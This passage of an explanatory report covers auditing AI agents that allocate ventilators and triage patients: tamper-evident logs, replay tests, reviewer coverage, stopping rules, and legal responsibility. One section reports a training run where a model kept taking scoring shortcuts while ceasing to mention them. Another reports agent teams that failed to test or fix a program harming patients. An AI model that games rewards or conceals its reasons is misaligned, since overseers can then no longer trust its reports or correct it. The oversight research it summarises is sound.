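3. It computes the new entry's digest from the previous digest, the sequence number and the new entry's contents, using a standard function called SHA-256.
4. To check the chain, a program starts at the beginning, recomputes every digest and reports the first mismatch or missing number.

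A toy version shows why this works. Suppose the starting value is 10 and the rule is

new digest = last two digits of (3 × previous digest + sum of the numbers in the entry)

The table shows what happens when someone changes the age of C's data from six hours to one.

| Entry | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|
| C's data is 6 hours old | 36 | 31 |
| Agent proposes 9, 6 and 5 | 28 | 13 |
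| Officer releases 20 ventilators | 04 | 59 |

If an employee edits only the first entry, its recorded digest is still 36, but its contents now give 31. Correcting that digest creates a mismatch in the second entry, and each further correction creates one in the next entry until the end of the log. The toy rule is easy to cheat because 8, 7 and 5 add up to the same total as 9, 6 and 5, but nobody has found two different texts with the same SHA-256 digest.

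Someone who controls the whole database can still alter an entry and recompute every digest from there onwards, and the new chain will pass the check. Both *aiAuthZ* and *CLQT* (2026), a test of AI portfolio managers that chains together what each agent saw and decided, acknowledge this limit. The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest digest where the hub can't change it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this, a public ledger with copies on many computers. It also notes that the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection.

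The hub could email the latest digest to all three hospitals every hour. C's managers would then have "04" in their inbox and would know that a chain ending in 59 was not the original. Entries added since the last email could still be altered without detection. They could also simply be deleted, because a chain with its last few entries missing still passes the check.

The chain protects what people and software wrote, whether or not it was true. If C's system had stamped the old count with the current time, the chain would preserve that false time. It also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, such as a call from a friend at hospital A asking for an extra machine, because sequence numbers only expose an entry that someone removed from the middle. The best check on both problems is a second record that the hub doesn't control, such as C's own log of when its nurse did the count.

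### Hand-off records for emergency triage

*TriAgent* (2026) describes a system developed in Qatar for emergencies in which doctors don't have the patient's history. A language model coordinates modules that assess urgency, find similar past cases, draft treatment and check for drug conflicts and allergies. A model from a different company helps review the result unless the case goes straight to the emergency pathway.

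Every module adds a hand-off record with its name, input, a summary of its reasoning, its output, confidence, any caveats, a suggested next step and the time it finished. A skipped module leaves a standard entry, so an auditor can tell a skipped allergy check from one whose record went missing.

The format has no fields for the model version, the protocol version or the person who approved the decision, though the system can store clinicians' feedback separately. It has only one timestamp, so at the hub it would record when the agent finished its plan, but not the age of C's data unless the input included it.

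The researchers tested the system on records of 1,000 past visits to a Boston emergency department, rewritten as fragmentary accounts in the patient's voice. It recognised 85.0% of the most critical patients and matched the nurse's category in 65.7% of all cases. The best simpler set-up with the same language model scored 14.7% and 43.4% on these measures. The results are good evidence that the design improves triage on past cases, but they provide little evidence about the audit trail. The researchers confirmed that the trail recorded the system's routing, sources and safety checks, but they report no attempt by an outsider to reconstruct a decision from it.

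Of the cases with detailed logs of the review step, the reviewer sent 38.2% back for correction at least once. The researchers couldn't fully compare the plans before and after correction because the system hadn't saved the earlier version. An auditor investigating a harmful prescription would want that comparison.

### Proving that the ledger is complete

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) takes a more mathematical approach. In its architecture, Agentic Redux, several agents each see only part of the data and can only make proposals. A central meta-agent sees everything and checks each proposal against a list of *invariants*, rules that must hold at all times.

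The central check stops separate agents from together promising more than is in stock, a mistake they could easily make. Suppose one agent promises 12 ventilators to A while another promises 11 to B. Each agent sees 20 in stock, so each promise looks fine, but they total 23. The meta-agent would approve the first promise and reject the second because it would break the rule "never promise more than 20".

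The meta-agent also writes one entry in a ledger for every decision. The entry marks the proposal as approved, rejected or escalated to a person, with the reason for any refusal. Sterling proves two main results for domains whose rules can take the form of such checks:

- If the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every later state, whatever the agents propose. This includes proposals that come from a model's invented facts or from deliberate manipulation.
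- The ledger gains exactly one entry per decision, and nothing alters an entry afterwards.

A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the formal proofs, while Sterling directed it and caught errors in earlier versions. Sterling also provides working code for two domains, billing for drug tests under Arizona's Medicaid programme and disclosing software security flaws. Neither involves dividing scarce supplies, though the billing rules resemble a small rationing scheme because they limit how many tests a patient can have in a given period.

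The proofs do not cover badly written rules or inaccurate outside reports. A rule against using counts more than an hour old would have stopped the hub's plan if C's timestamp was right. If the timestamp falsely made the count look recent, the meta-agent would have approved the plan and accurately recorded its approval. Many rationing principles are also hard to write as checks. "Never ship more than 20" is easy, but "treat similar patients alike" needs a definition of "similar".

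A person who handles an escalated decision can break the invariants, but must log the decision in the same format as the meta-agent. The version of the proof that includes this person assumes that all activity stops until they decide. That may be tolerable in billing, but at the hub, the 16 ventilators that are safe to send would wait in the warehouse while the officer phoned C about the other four, unless the software had already dispatched the 16 as a separate decision.

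### When a model leaves out its real reasons

Even a complete, unaltered record can mislead an auditor about why an agent made a decision, because a model's explanation may not reflect its real reasons.

Models in training sometimes find shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

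According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, so the model had neither stopped cheating nor become more honest about its work. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, an auditor who counted only the ones the model mentioned would have seen a fall of about 10%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

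This was one small run, not part of any production model, and it had nothing to do with medicine. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so written reasoning is worth keeping. But the result suggests that a health agency could easily make a mistake by training its agent never to mention a patient's insurance, because the agent might stop writing about insurance and go on using it. The problem may also be growing. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on December 2, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

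### Running the decision again

Investigators at Anthropic treat a model's reasoning cautiously. When they examine harmful behaviour, they also look at what the model did in similar runs and how its behaviour changed when they altered or removed part of the situation. An auditor can do the same with an allocation if the record includes everything the agent received.

The simplest method is *replay*, which means giving the agent the same inputs again. If 20 reruns of the hub's case all produce the same split of 9, 6 and 5, the agent normally handles those facts this way. If only 11 do, the original split was partly due to chance, and any confident explanation of it is suspect.

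A *changed-input test* applies the twin-pair test to a single past decision by altering one fact and rerunning the case. Suppose the agent had proposed 8, 6 and 6 and cited better staffing at C. The auditor could set C's staffing equal to the other hospitals' and run the case 20 more times. If the agent still nearly always proposes 8, 6 and 6, staffing probably wasn't the reason. If swapping the hospitals' names changes the split, the names probably mattered.

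The test can miss a real cause if two facts would each have been enough to lead the agent to the same choice, because removing only one leaves the choice unchanged. The auditor should therefore also try removing several facts together. Reruns show what the agent tends to do, so even when many of them agree, they are strong evidence about the original decision rather than a record of it.

Replay may also fail to reproduce the answer. The developer may have withdrawn the model, a query for bed counts will return today's numbers, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Reducing the randomness does not fully solve the problem. *TriAgent* set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Across three runs, it made the same decision about sending a patient to the emergency pathway in 93.3% of cases and gave the same final recommendation in 80%, but it put the patient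 in the same urgency category in only 50%. The model had described the patient's main complaint in different words each time, and an ordinary classifier used those words to choose the category.

If half the cases varied across three runs, pairs of runs must have disagreed on at least a third of the cases on average. Yet when the researchers replaced the language model with one from another company, the category changed in only 7.7% of cases. Changing the model would be unlikely to matter less than rerunning it unless the comparison held some steps fixed that the reruns did not.

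In practice, the system should save every model output and every tool reply. An auditor who feeds the saved description of the complaint back into the classifier will get the original category every time. Sterling likewise treats the replies from models and tools as a fixed list in the proofs, so the rest of the system behaves identically on every run. Replaying these records shows whether the software handled the model's answer correctly, but not why the model gave that answer. This is another good reason to let a model extract facts and leave the ranking to a formula, since an auditor can then reproduce the ranking exactly.

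### Privacy, retention and the cost of recording

A full record of a patient-level decision contains the patient's diagnosis, age and chance of survival, and the name of whoever denied the patient a ventilator. HL7 expects only security, privacy and records staff to access raw audit entries, though those staff can prepare reports for others. A family that appeals could receive a report about its own relative, without the records of the patients who ranked higher.

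Privacy rules may require a hospital to erase old data, but erasing data from a hash chain would normally make the chain fail its check. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive contents and computing the chain from their digests. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted contents, keeps the rest of the entry and logs the erasure, and the chain still passes its check. A digest can still reveal a value such as a patient's age, because anyone can compute the digest of every age from 0 to 110 and look for a match. Mixing a random secret into each digest, and erasing the secret with the contents, prevents this.

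After the erasure, an outsider could prove that the hospital refused someone a ventilator at 03:10 but could no longer reconstruct why. The retention period therefore has to outlast appeals, inquiries and lawsuits.

Logging events takes very little computing time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a typical delay of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage for each event in a hash-chained log, with the full documents stored elsewhere. For an agent that made 60 decisions an hour, with ten events each, logging would take about 0.03 seconds and 300 kilobytes an hour. Having another model scan the contents would take much longer, but that can usually wait until after the emergency.

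The main burden of keeping an audit trail is the staff time it takes. If each review also required a 90-second form, two reviewers who could together complete 20 reviews an hour would complete only 16, and four more decisions an hour would go out unreviewed. Software should fill in everything it can and ask the reviewer only for the new fact or protocol clause behind a change.

Disasters also cut power and phone lines, so the hub needs a paper form for recording the time, the figures used and how old each one was, the split, and the officer's name. Someone can enter the form into the system later, with the times of both the decision and the entry. A slip that reads "C: 8 patients, counted 02:00" would show that the figure was stale as clearly as a database record would.

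## Checking decisions when reviewers are overloaded

An audit trail only helps if somebody reads it. If an agent makes 60 decisions an hour and reviewers have time to check 20, most decisions take effect before anyone has looked at them. Reviewers can use their time to check individual decisions, such as whether the agent was right to refuse a patient a bed. They can also do a *statistical audit*, which examines many decisions together to estimate how often the agent is wrong and whom its mistakes hurt. An audit usually comes too late to help any particular patient, but it can reveal a fault that looks harmless case by case, such as a slight tendency to put women lower in the queue.

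The evidence comes from simulations of triage, experiments with AI reviewers on other tasks, and a pilot scheme for repeat prescriptions.

### Coverage and detection

*Coverage* is the share of decisions that someone reviews. *Detection* is the share of faults that reviewers find among the decisions they review. Multiplying the two gives the share of all faults that reviewers catch:

faults caught = coverage × detection

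If reviewers pick 20 of 60 decisions at random and notice 60% of the faults in them, they catch a third of 60%, or 20%, of all faults. If they pick well, they review more than a third of the faulty decisions, and the formula should use that larger share.

Hurrying the reviewers may not help. At three minutes per case instead of six, they can check 40 decisions, but if detection falls from 60% to 30%, they still catch only 20% of the faults. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence of a similar effect in patent offices. When a promotion cuts examiners' time per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Tired reviewers of an allocation agent might likewise begin to approve everything.

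An agency can measure coverage directly, but it has no list of the faults that reviewers missed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the decisions awaiting approval and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, detection is about 60%, though with so few errors the true figure could be from 39% to 78%. The same test provides an estimate of *d* in the escalation formula while the system is running. The software must block any planted order that a reviewer approves. The paper also calls for a maximum load per reviewer, above which the agency must slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

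### A simulated disaster with too few auditors

*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) measured coverage and detection separately in a simulated disaster. Patients arrived over time and competed for five or eight hospital beds, which freed up slowly. Arslan tested for bias with twin pairs, using attributes from *KillBench* such as religion or phone brand, and counted a pair as biased if the twins got different outcomes.

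The simulation ran 192 episodes with 2,304 pairs, all on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In half the episodes, a single agent assessed the patients, allocated the beds and audited its own decisions. In the other half, four agents assessed, three allocated and two audited. Arslan also varied the arrival rate, the number of beds, and whether the auditors could review everything or only one decision per time step.

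Dividing the work did not make the outcomes measurably fairer. The single agent treated 6.9% of pairs unequally (79 of 1,152) and the nine agents 6.1% (70 of 1,152), a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.498). The two systems differed much more in how many problems they flagged. Arslan checked decisions against five policies, including bans on discrimination and on citing invented facts. The single agent flagged well under 1% of its own decisions, while the separate auditors flagged 7% to 62%, depending on the policy.

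The table shows how those auditors did on biased pairs. The counts in the second column and the detection rate in the last row are calculated from Arslan's percentages.

| Auditors' capacity and queue | Biased pairs | Coverage | Detection | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited reviews | 38 | 100% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| One review per step, first come, first served | 32 | 65.6% | 85.7% | 56.2% |
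| One review per step, riskiest first | 24 | 91.7% | 86.4% | 79.2% |

In the overloaded case, 56.2% were caught (0.656 × 0.857). There was no record of anyone noticing a problem in the other 44%, and the auditors never opened most of those pairs.

Reordering the queue recovered most of the lost coverage. Arslan reran the overloaded episodes with the auditors first reviewing decisions that refused a patient or named a protected attribute in their stated reasons. Coverage of biased pairs rose to 91.7% with no additional capacity (*p* = 0.028). The share caught also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount (*p* = 0.092). Both warning signs could fail in a real shortage. If the agent refuses most patients, refusals no longer help auditors decide which decisions to check first. A model can also use a protected attribute without mentioning it, just as Google's model used shortcuts it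 didn't mention.

All of these results are based on few biased pairs. The finding that detection held up under overload depends on 18 catches out of 21, which fits a true rate from 65% to 95%. The rerun used the same cases but apparently produced 24 biased pairs instead of 32, so the model's answers probably vary between runs and some of the measured bias may be noise. Arslan included no identical pairs to check this.

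The study also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because random flagging could catch about as many biased pairs as the real auditors did. If the 62% flag rate was for discrimination, and a flag on either twin counts as a catch, an auditor that flagged 62% of decisions at random would catch 86% of biased pairs (1 − 0.38²).

Arslan had expected overload to worsen the auditors' judgement, because research on human auditors suggests that time pressure does. But each audit was a separate call to the model, so a long queue didn't reduce the time available for each case. With human auditors, coverage and detection might both fall. Somebody also has to act on the flags. The auditors caught most of the biased outcomes, yet the nine agents' final outcomes were about as biased as the single agent's.

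### AI agents as reviewers

If human reviewers can't keep up, an agency could use AI reviewers, which can open every case. Judging by Arslan's single agent, an agent should not review its own work. A different model is a better choice, though it is less independent than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

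Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. If the second reviewer misses 60% of the faults the first missed, 12% get past both. Shared mistakes are also hard to find, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, because measuring them usually requires the right answers, which are unavailable where oversight matters most.

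AI reviewers may not check carefully either. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models reviewed research papers containing 145 planted errors and found only a small fraction of them. Adding a one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found.

AI overseers can also be too suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by AI overseers on compliance tasks. Elaborate records of how the work was done led some overseers to confidently reject correct work, though the records did not make them miss errors. This is a problem for rationing, which needs detailed records, because every false alarm takes up a person's time.

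False alarms limit how much an AI reviewer helps. Suppose 3 of an hour's 60 decisions are wrong, and the AI flags 80% of the wrong ones and a quarter of the right ones. That makes about 17 flags, which the two human reviewers can handle because they can check 20 cases an hour. If they correct 60% of the wrong decisions they see, they correct 48% of all wrong decisions, compared with 20% when they choose cases at random. If the AI instead flags half of the right decisions, there are about 31 flags, the reviewers can check only 20, and the share corrected falls to 31%.

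Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, recommend this kind of two-tier system for hospitals, with people also checking the AI reviewers periodically. That seems the right role for AI reviewers in rationing. There isn't good evidence for letting them replace people, least of all on questions of value.

### Debate between allocation agents

A second agent could argue with the first instead of only flagging its decisions. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran 600 debates between agents built on two older open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The agents had to divide three intensive care beds, two ventilators, nursing hours and other resources among eight invented patients. One agent received documents on an ethical theory. Its opponent received either no such guidance or instructions to discriminate by age,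 race, gender and other attributes. After three rounds, each submitted a final allocation.

One measure was the share of the worst-off patient's needs that an allocation met. When the guided agent had a theory that puts the worst-off first, its allocations averaged 0.67 against the neutral opponent and 0.59 against the biased one, so arguing with a biased agent made the guided agent's allocation somewhat worse. The biased agent finished at 0.06 against this guided agent, and at 0.50 when the guided agent had a theory that gives extra weight to disadvantaged patients.

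Chaki and colleagues conclude that debate moderates bias but does not remove it. They link the remaining bias to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining several people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. A simpler explanation is that one agent had orders to discriminate. The measure is also generous, since it counts a need as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, even one hour of nursing.

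Chaki and colleagues argue that debate between two agents can produce a fairer allocation than either would have reached alone. But the agents still ended with different allocations, so someone would have to choose one. Debate may be more useful for identifying cases that need human review, namely those where the agents' final allocations differ widely.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

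Cooperating agents can fail through *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each leaves a problem for the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had either one agent or a team of nine write a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which to sacrifice.

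The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 or less with two other Claude models. When the task was recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A hospital therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's record on another task.

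Catching fewer cases also keeps spending closer to the limit, so it is not simply a worse result. The way the teams reached it is more worrying. They were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it was harming patients, or to try to fix it once they knew. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. A model classified the behaviours with access to each run's result, which might have biased its classifications, although it had to support each finding with a quotation.

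Having the agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one agent as safety lead and letting it change any part of the program worked well with three of the five models. The most reliable fix was to name a safety lead and also have the coordinating agent write down the safety requirements. At a hub where one agent reads the data, another splits the stock and a third books the trucks, each could do its own job correctly and still miss that hospital C's count was out of date. Someone needs the job of checking the whole plan. A named person might do this as well as a named agent, though the experiment didn't test that.

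### Random samples alongside risky cases

Reviewing the riskiest decisions first catches more faults, but it distorts the estimate of the agent's error rate and misses faults in decisions wrongly ranked as low-risk. An agency should therefore also review some decisions chosen at random. If the agent makes 60 decisions an hour and reviewers can check 20, they could check the 16 riskiest and 4 chosen at random from the other 44. If 40 random checks over ten hours find two faults, the best estimate is 22 faults among the 440 lower-ranked decisions, though the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 73.

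Rare faults take many checks to find. If a fault affects a share *f* of decisions, then

chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random checks = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a reviewer needs to check 299 decisions at random to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it affects 0.1%, the reviewer needs to check 2,995. Both figures assume that the reviewer always recognises the fault. A reviewer who recognises it only 60% of the time would notice a 1% fault in 0.6% of checks, and would need 498 checks instead of 299.

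At four random checks an hour, reviewers would need just over three days to complete 299. The worst of the crisis may have passed by then, so most of this auditing has to happen in rehearsals.

Some checks need hardly any of the reviewers' time. Software can add pairs of invented cases to the agent's workload, identical except for one detail that shouldn't affect the decision, then cancel the resulting orders and compare the agent's answers. It can also compare real outcomes by group, such as whether patients who need an interpreter get beds as often as equally ill patients who don't. An agency needs both checks because an agent could treat the two cases in every pair alike and still send too little to poorer districts if their hospitals tend to report late.

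### A phased audit in Utah

Utah is testing a phased audit of an AI system that renews prescriptions, a routine task in which patients don't compete for supplies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) requires physicians to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

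If physicians find no serious faults in *n* cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious faults is below about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 1.2% after 250 cases and 0.24% after 1,250. The monthly sample is much weaker. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month, a 5–10% sample would have only a 39–63% chance of including at least one case with a fault that affects 1% of renewals.

Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the pilot's first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The figure rises to 97% when it includes cases in which a second physician sided with the AI. But only disagreements got a second opinion, so second opinions could only raise the figure. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

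Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so it is apparently not being rushed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) states that the second phase will begin only after the system has shown consistent safety. The agreement lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for moving to the next phase or stopping.

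### Deciding in advance when to stop

A *stopping rule* specifies in advance what evidence will make staff pause the agent. Without one, managers may dismiss each fault during a crisis. A single grave fault, such as withdrawing a ventilator without human approval, should be enough to pause the agent. For lesser faults, the rule has to allow for chance, which is harder when checks are frequent. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on a fresh batch of decisions every day for 20 days, has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

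*Anytime-valid* tests avoid this problem. As *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains, they stay valid however often people look at the results and whenever they decide to stop. One version works like a bet against the claim that at most 1% of decisions are faulty:

1. Staff start with one point.
2. Each fault they find multiplies their points by 5, because a fault is five times as likely if the true rate is 5% as it is at 1%.
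3. Each clean check multiplies their points by about 0.96 (0.95 ÷ 0.99), for the same reason.
4. They pause the agent if they reach 20 points.

If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 points is at most 5%. Three faults in the first 47 checks would be enough to reach 20. If the true fault rate were 5%, the rule would need roughly 90 checks on average, which would take nearly a day at four checks an hour, so it can't replace an immediate stop for grave faults.

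Staff who pause the agent need another way to work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises agencies to have people keep making some decisions so that they stay in practice. It also advises giving someone the authority to cut off the agent's tools and reverse its pending actions.

### Monitoring an ability across many tasks

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for monitoring after deployment. They want separate tests for changes in the incoming data and for declines in performance. After an earthquake, a test on the data could detect incomplete records within an hour, long before anyone knew which decisions were wrong.

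Real rationing decisions are too rare in ordinary times to provide much data. Kellogg and colleagues propose *capability-based monitoring*, which tracks an ability, such as summarising or extracting facts, across all the tasks that use it. They imagine a hospital that uses one model for three kinds of summary. Each kind omits information too rarely for anyone to notice, but the pooled results show that omissions happen when the input is too long. By the sample-size formula, if a fault affects 1% of outputs, 100 checks on one task have a 63% chance of revealing it, and 300 checks pooled across three tasks have a 95% chance.

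A hospital could use this approach to discover in routine use that its model overlooks the times on test results, and fix the problem before a crisis, when an outdated ventilator count could affect the model's output. But the approach is still a proposal, and a model that reads tidy discharge letters well may do badly with notes scribbled after an explosion. Kellogg and colleagues expect the riskiest uses, such as recommending treatment with no human in the loop, to need separate monitoring.

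A hub that divides its stock once a day would take about ten months to collect 299 real decisions. It could instead run the agent overnight on 299 invented shortages, each with an outdated count from one hospital, and use ordinary software to check whether the agent flags that count. To test the officer as well, the hub could occasionally send them a plan based on an outdated count and see whether they phone the hospital. The warehouse would be set to block the order.

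## Who answers when an allocation goes wrong

Suppose the agent at the hub has read hospital C's 02:00 count of 8 patients, the true number is now 12, and the duty officer releases 9, 6 and 5 ventilators after nine seconds without phoning anyone. That afternoon, a patient at C dies waiting for a machine. With the right count, C would have received seven. When the family asks who was responsible, they could mean any of these things:

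- *Causal responsibility* belongs to anyone whose act or omission contributed to the death. That includes the nurse at C who didn't send a new count because she was resuscitating someone.
- *Blame* belongs to people who acted wrongly and have no good excuse. The nurse probably deserves none.
- *Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and answer for it. The hub's director may have it without ever having seen the plan.
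- *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm. It can fall on a company that took every reasonable care.

No court seems to have ruled on rationing by an AI agent, so the evidence consists of statutes, official guidance, philosophical arguments and accidents with other machines.

### What each party owed the patient

| Party | What it could have done | Its best excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Made the agent flag any count more than an hour old | The instructions told the hub to check the dates |
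| Hospital C | Sent a new count when its need rose | Its nurses were busy keeping patients alive |
| Hub | Shown the age of each count and given officers time to phone | The developer had described the agent as safe if a person approved its plans |
| Duty officer | Phoned C before releasing the order | The screen showed only "9, 6, 5" |
| Health authority | Set a maximum age for data and required rehearsals | It left daily operations to the hub |

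Most of these excuses shift the blame to somebody else in the table. The hub's excuse seems the weakest, because it chose the rule, the screen and the staffing, and could have fixed all three cheaply before the crisis. How much blame the officer deserves depends on what the screen showed. If it showed C's figure in red beside a phone number, taking only nine seconds is hard to defend.

The family also has to work out how much the mistake reduced this patient's chance of survival. C had 12 patients and five machines, so seven went without. Two more machines would still have left five without. If C chose by lottery, this patient would have had a 2 in 7 (29%) chance of receiving one of the extra two. If 60% of ventilated patients survive, the mistake reduced this patient's chance of living by 17 percentage points. If C had ranked its patients and this one was sixth or seventh, the reduction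 was the full 60 points. The family's case may therefore depend more on C's ranking than on anything in the hub's records.

Hospitals A and B were also short of machines, and each received one more than it would have with the right count, so the number of deaths in the region may not have changed. Hospital C's patients still have a complaint, because they got less than the protocol entitled them to, but an inquiry that looked only at total deaths could miss it.

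### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that a learning machine can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and it goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The behaviour of a learning machine depends on what it has learned, so neither its makers nor its users can fully predict it.
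3. Some of the harm it does is therefore harm that nobody could foresee and prevent.
4. Nobody can fairly take the blame for that harm.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility can't close.

The first premise is too strong if it requires the developer to foresee the exact outcome. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know which child will run out. The developer likewise couldn't know that C's count would be six hours old that morning, but anyone who builds software for disasters can foresee that some data will be old.

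The second premise is at least as true of language models as of the machines Matthias had in mind, but it doesn't describe this case. The agent applied a simple proportional rule to an outdated number, as its instructions implied. A better example of a responsibility gap would be an agent that passed thorough testing and then gave C one machine fewer because of the format of C's bed report, since it would be hard to blame anyone for that.

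Even then, somebody chose to use the agent. A common reply to Matthias is that people who knowingly rely on something unpredictable must answer for the results, as the owner of a dangerous animal does. This seems right for liability, since the law can make an owner pay without proof of carelessness, but it is less convincing for blame. If the hub tested the agent properly and had good reason to think it would save lives, using it wasn't wrong, even if the outcome was bad.

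In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher worried that people want someone to punish after a death and may pick a scapegoat when nobody deserves it. At the hub, the likely scapegoat is the officer whose name is on the release.

In the ventilator case, several people each did something slightly wrong, and each can reasonably say that someone else should have caught their mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to prevent this, but it can't help afterwards if nobody at the hub or the developer met it.

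### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator usually had little control over what went wrong.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame went to the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on their control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The hub's officer is in much the same position if the screen shows when the agent read C's count but not when the nurse made it.

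A later case shows how unevenly the law can treat a company and its driver. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against complacency. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

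The driver was at fault, though, and the officer might be too. Elish's idea should not excuse everyone who works with a machine. A fair test is whether the officer had the information, time, competence, authority and workable alternative that meaningful control requires. An officer who had all five and released the plan without reading it deserves some blame. Without them, the officer could do little more than sign, and the blame belongs to whoever designed the job.

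### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't ban AI rationing, but it puts special duties on systems whose intended use it classes as high-risk. Point 5(d) of Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers emergency patient triage and the dispatch of emergency services. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or contractors acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce or revoke those services. Taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another in a public hospital would seem to count as revoking a service.

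The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software that prioritizes emergency department patients as high-risk, along with software that helps a local authority distribute a limited number of home-care hours. Under the draft, a company can't avoid the high-risk class by having a human approve each decision, because the class depends on what the system is for. It also can't do so by splitting an agent into several harmless-looking parts, because regulators will judge linked agents as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person.

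The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so none of the duties below would apply to an agent that sorts wounded soldiers at an army aid station.

*Article 14*, on the official AI Act Service Desk website, sets out the developer's main duty to the officer, which is to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The article mentions automation bias, but it doesn't set a minimum review time or require evidence that reviewers catch errors. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically.

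Most of the hub's duties would come under *Article 26*, on the same site. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed poses a risk, and immediately report serious incidents
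- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

A six-hour-old count arguably breaks the data rule, but only if the hub controls what C sends. A nine-second approval doesn't clearly break the oversight rule, because a competent, trained officer with full authority can still be hasty. The Act mostly requires that good oversight be possible and does much less to ensure that it happens.

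Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the system's effect on people's rights before first using it. The assessment covers who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how to complain. A hub that did this honestly would probably have had to write down what happens when a hospital stops reporting.

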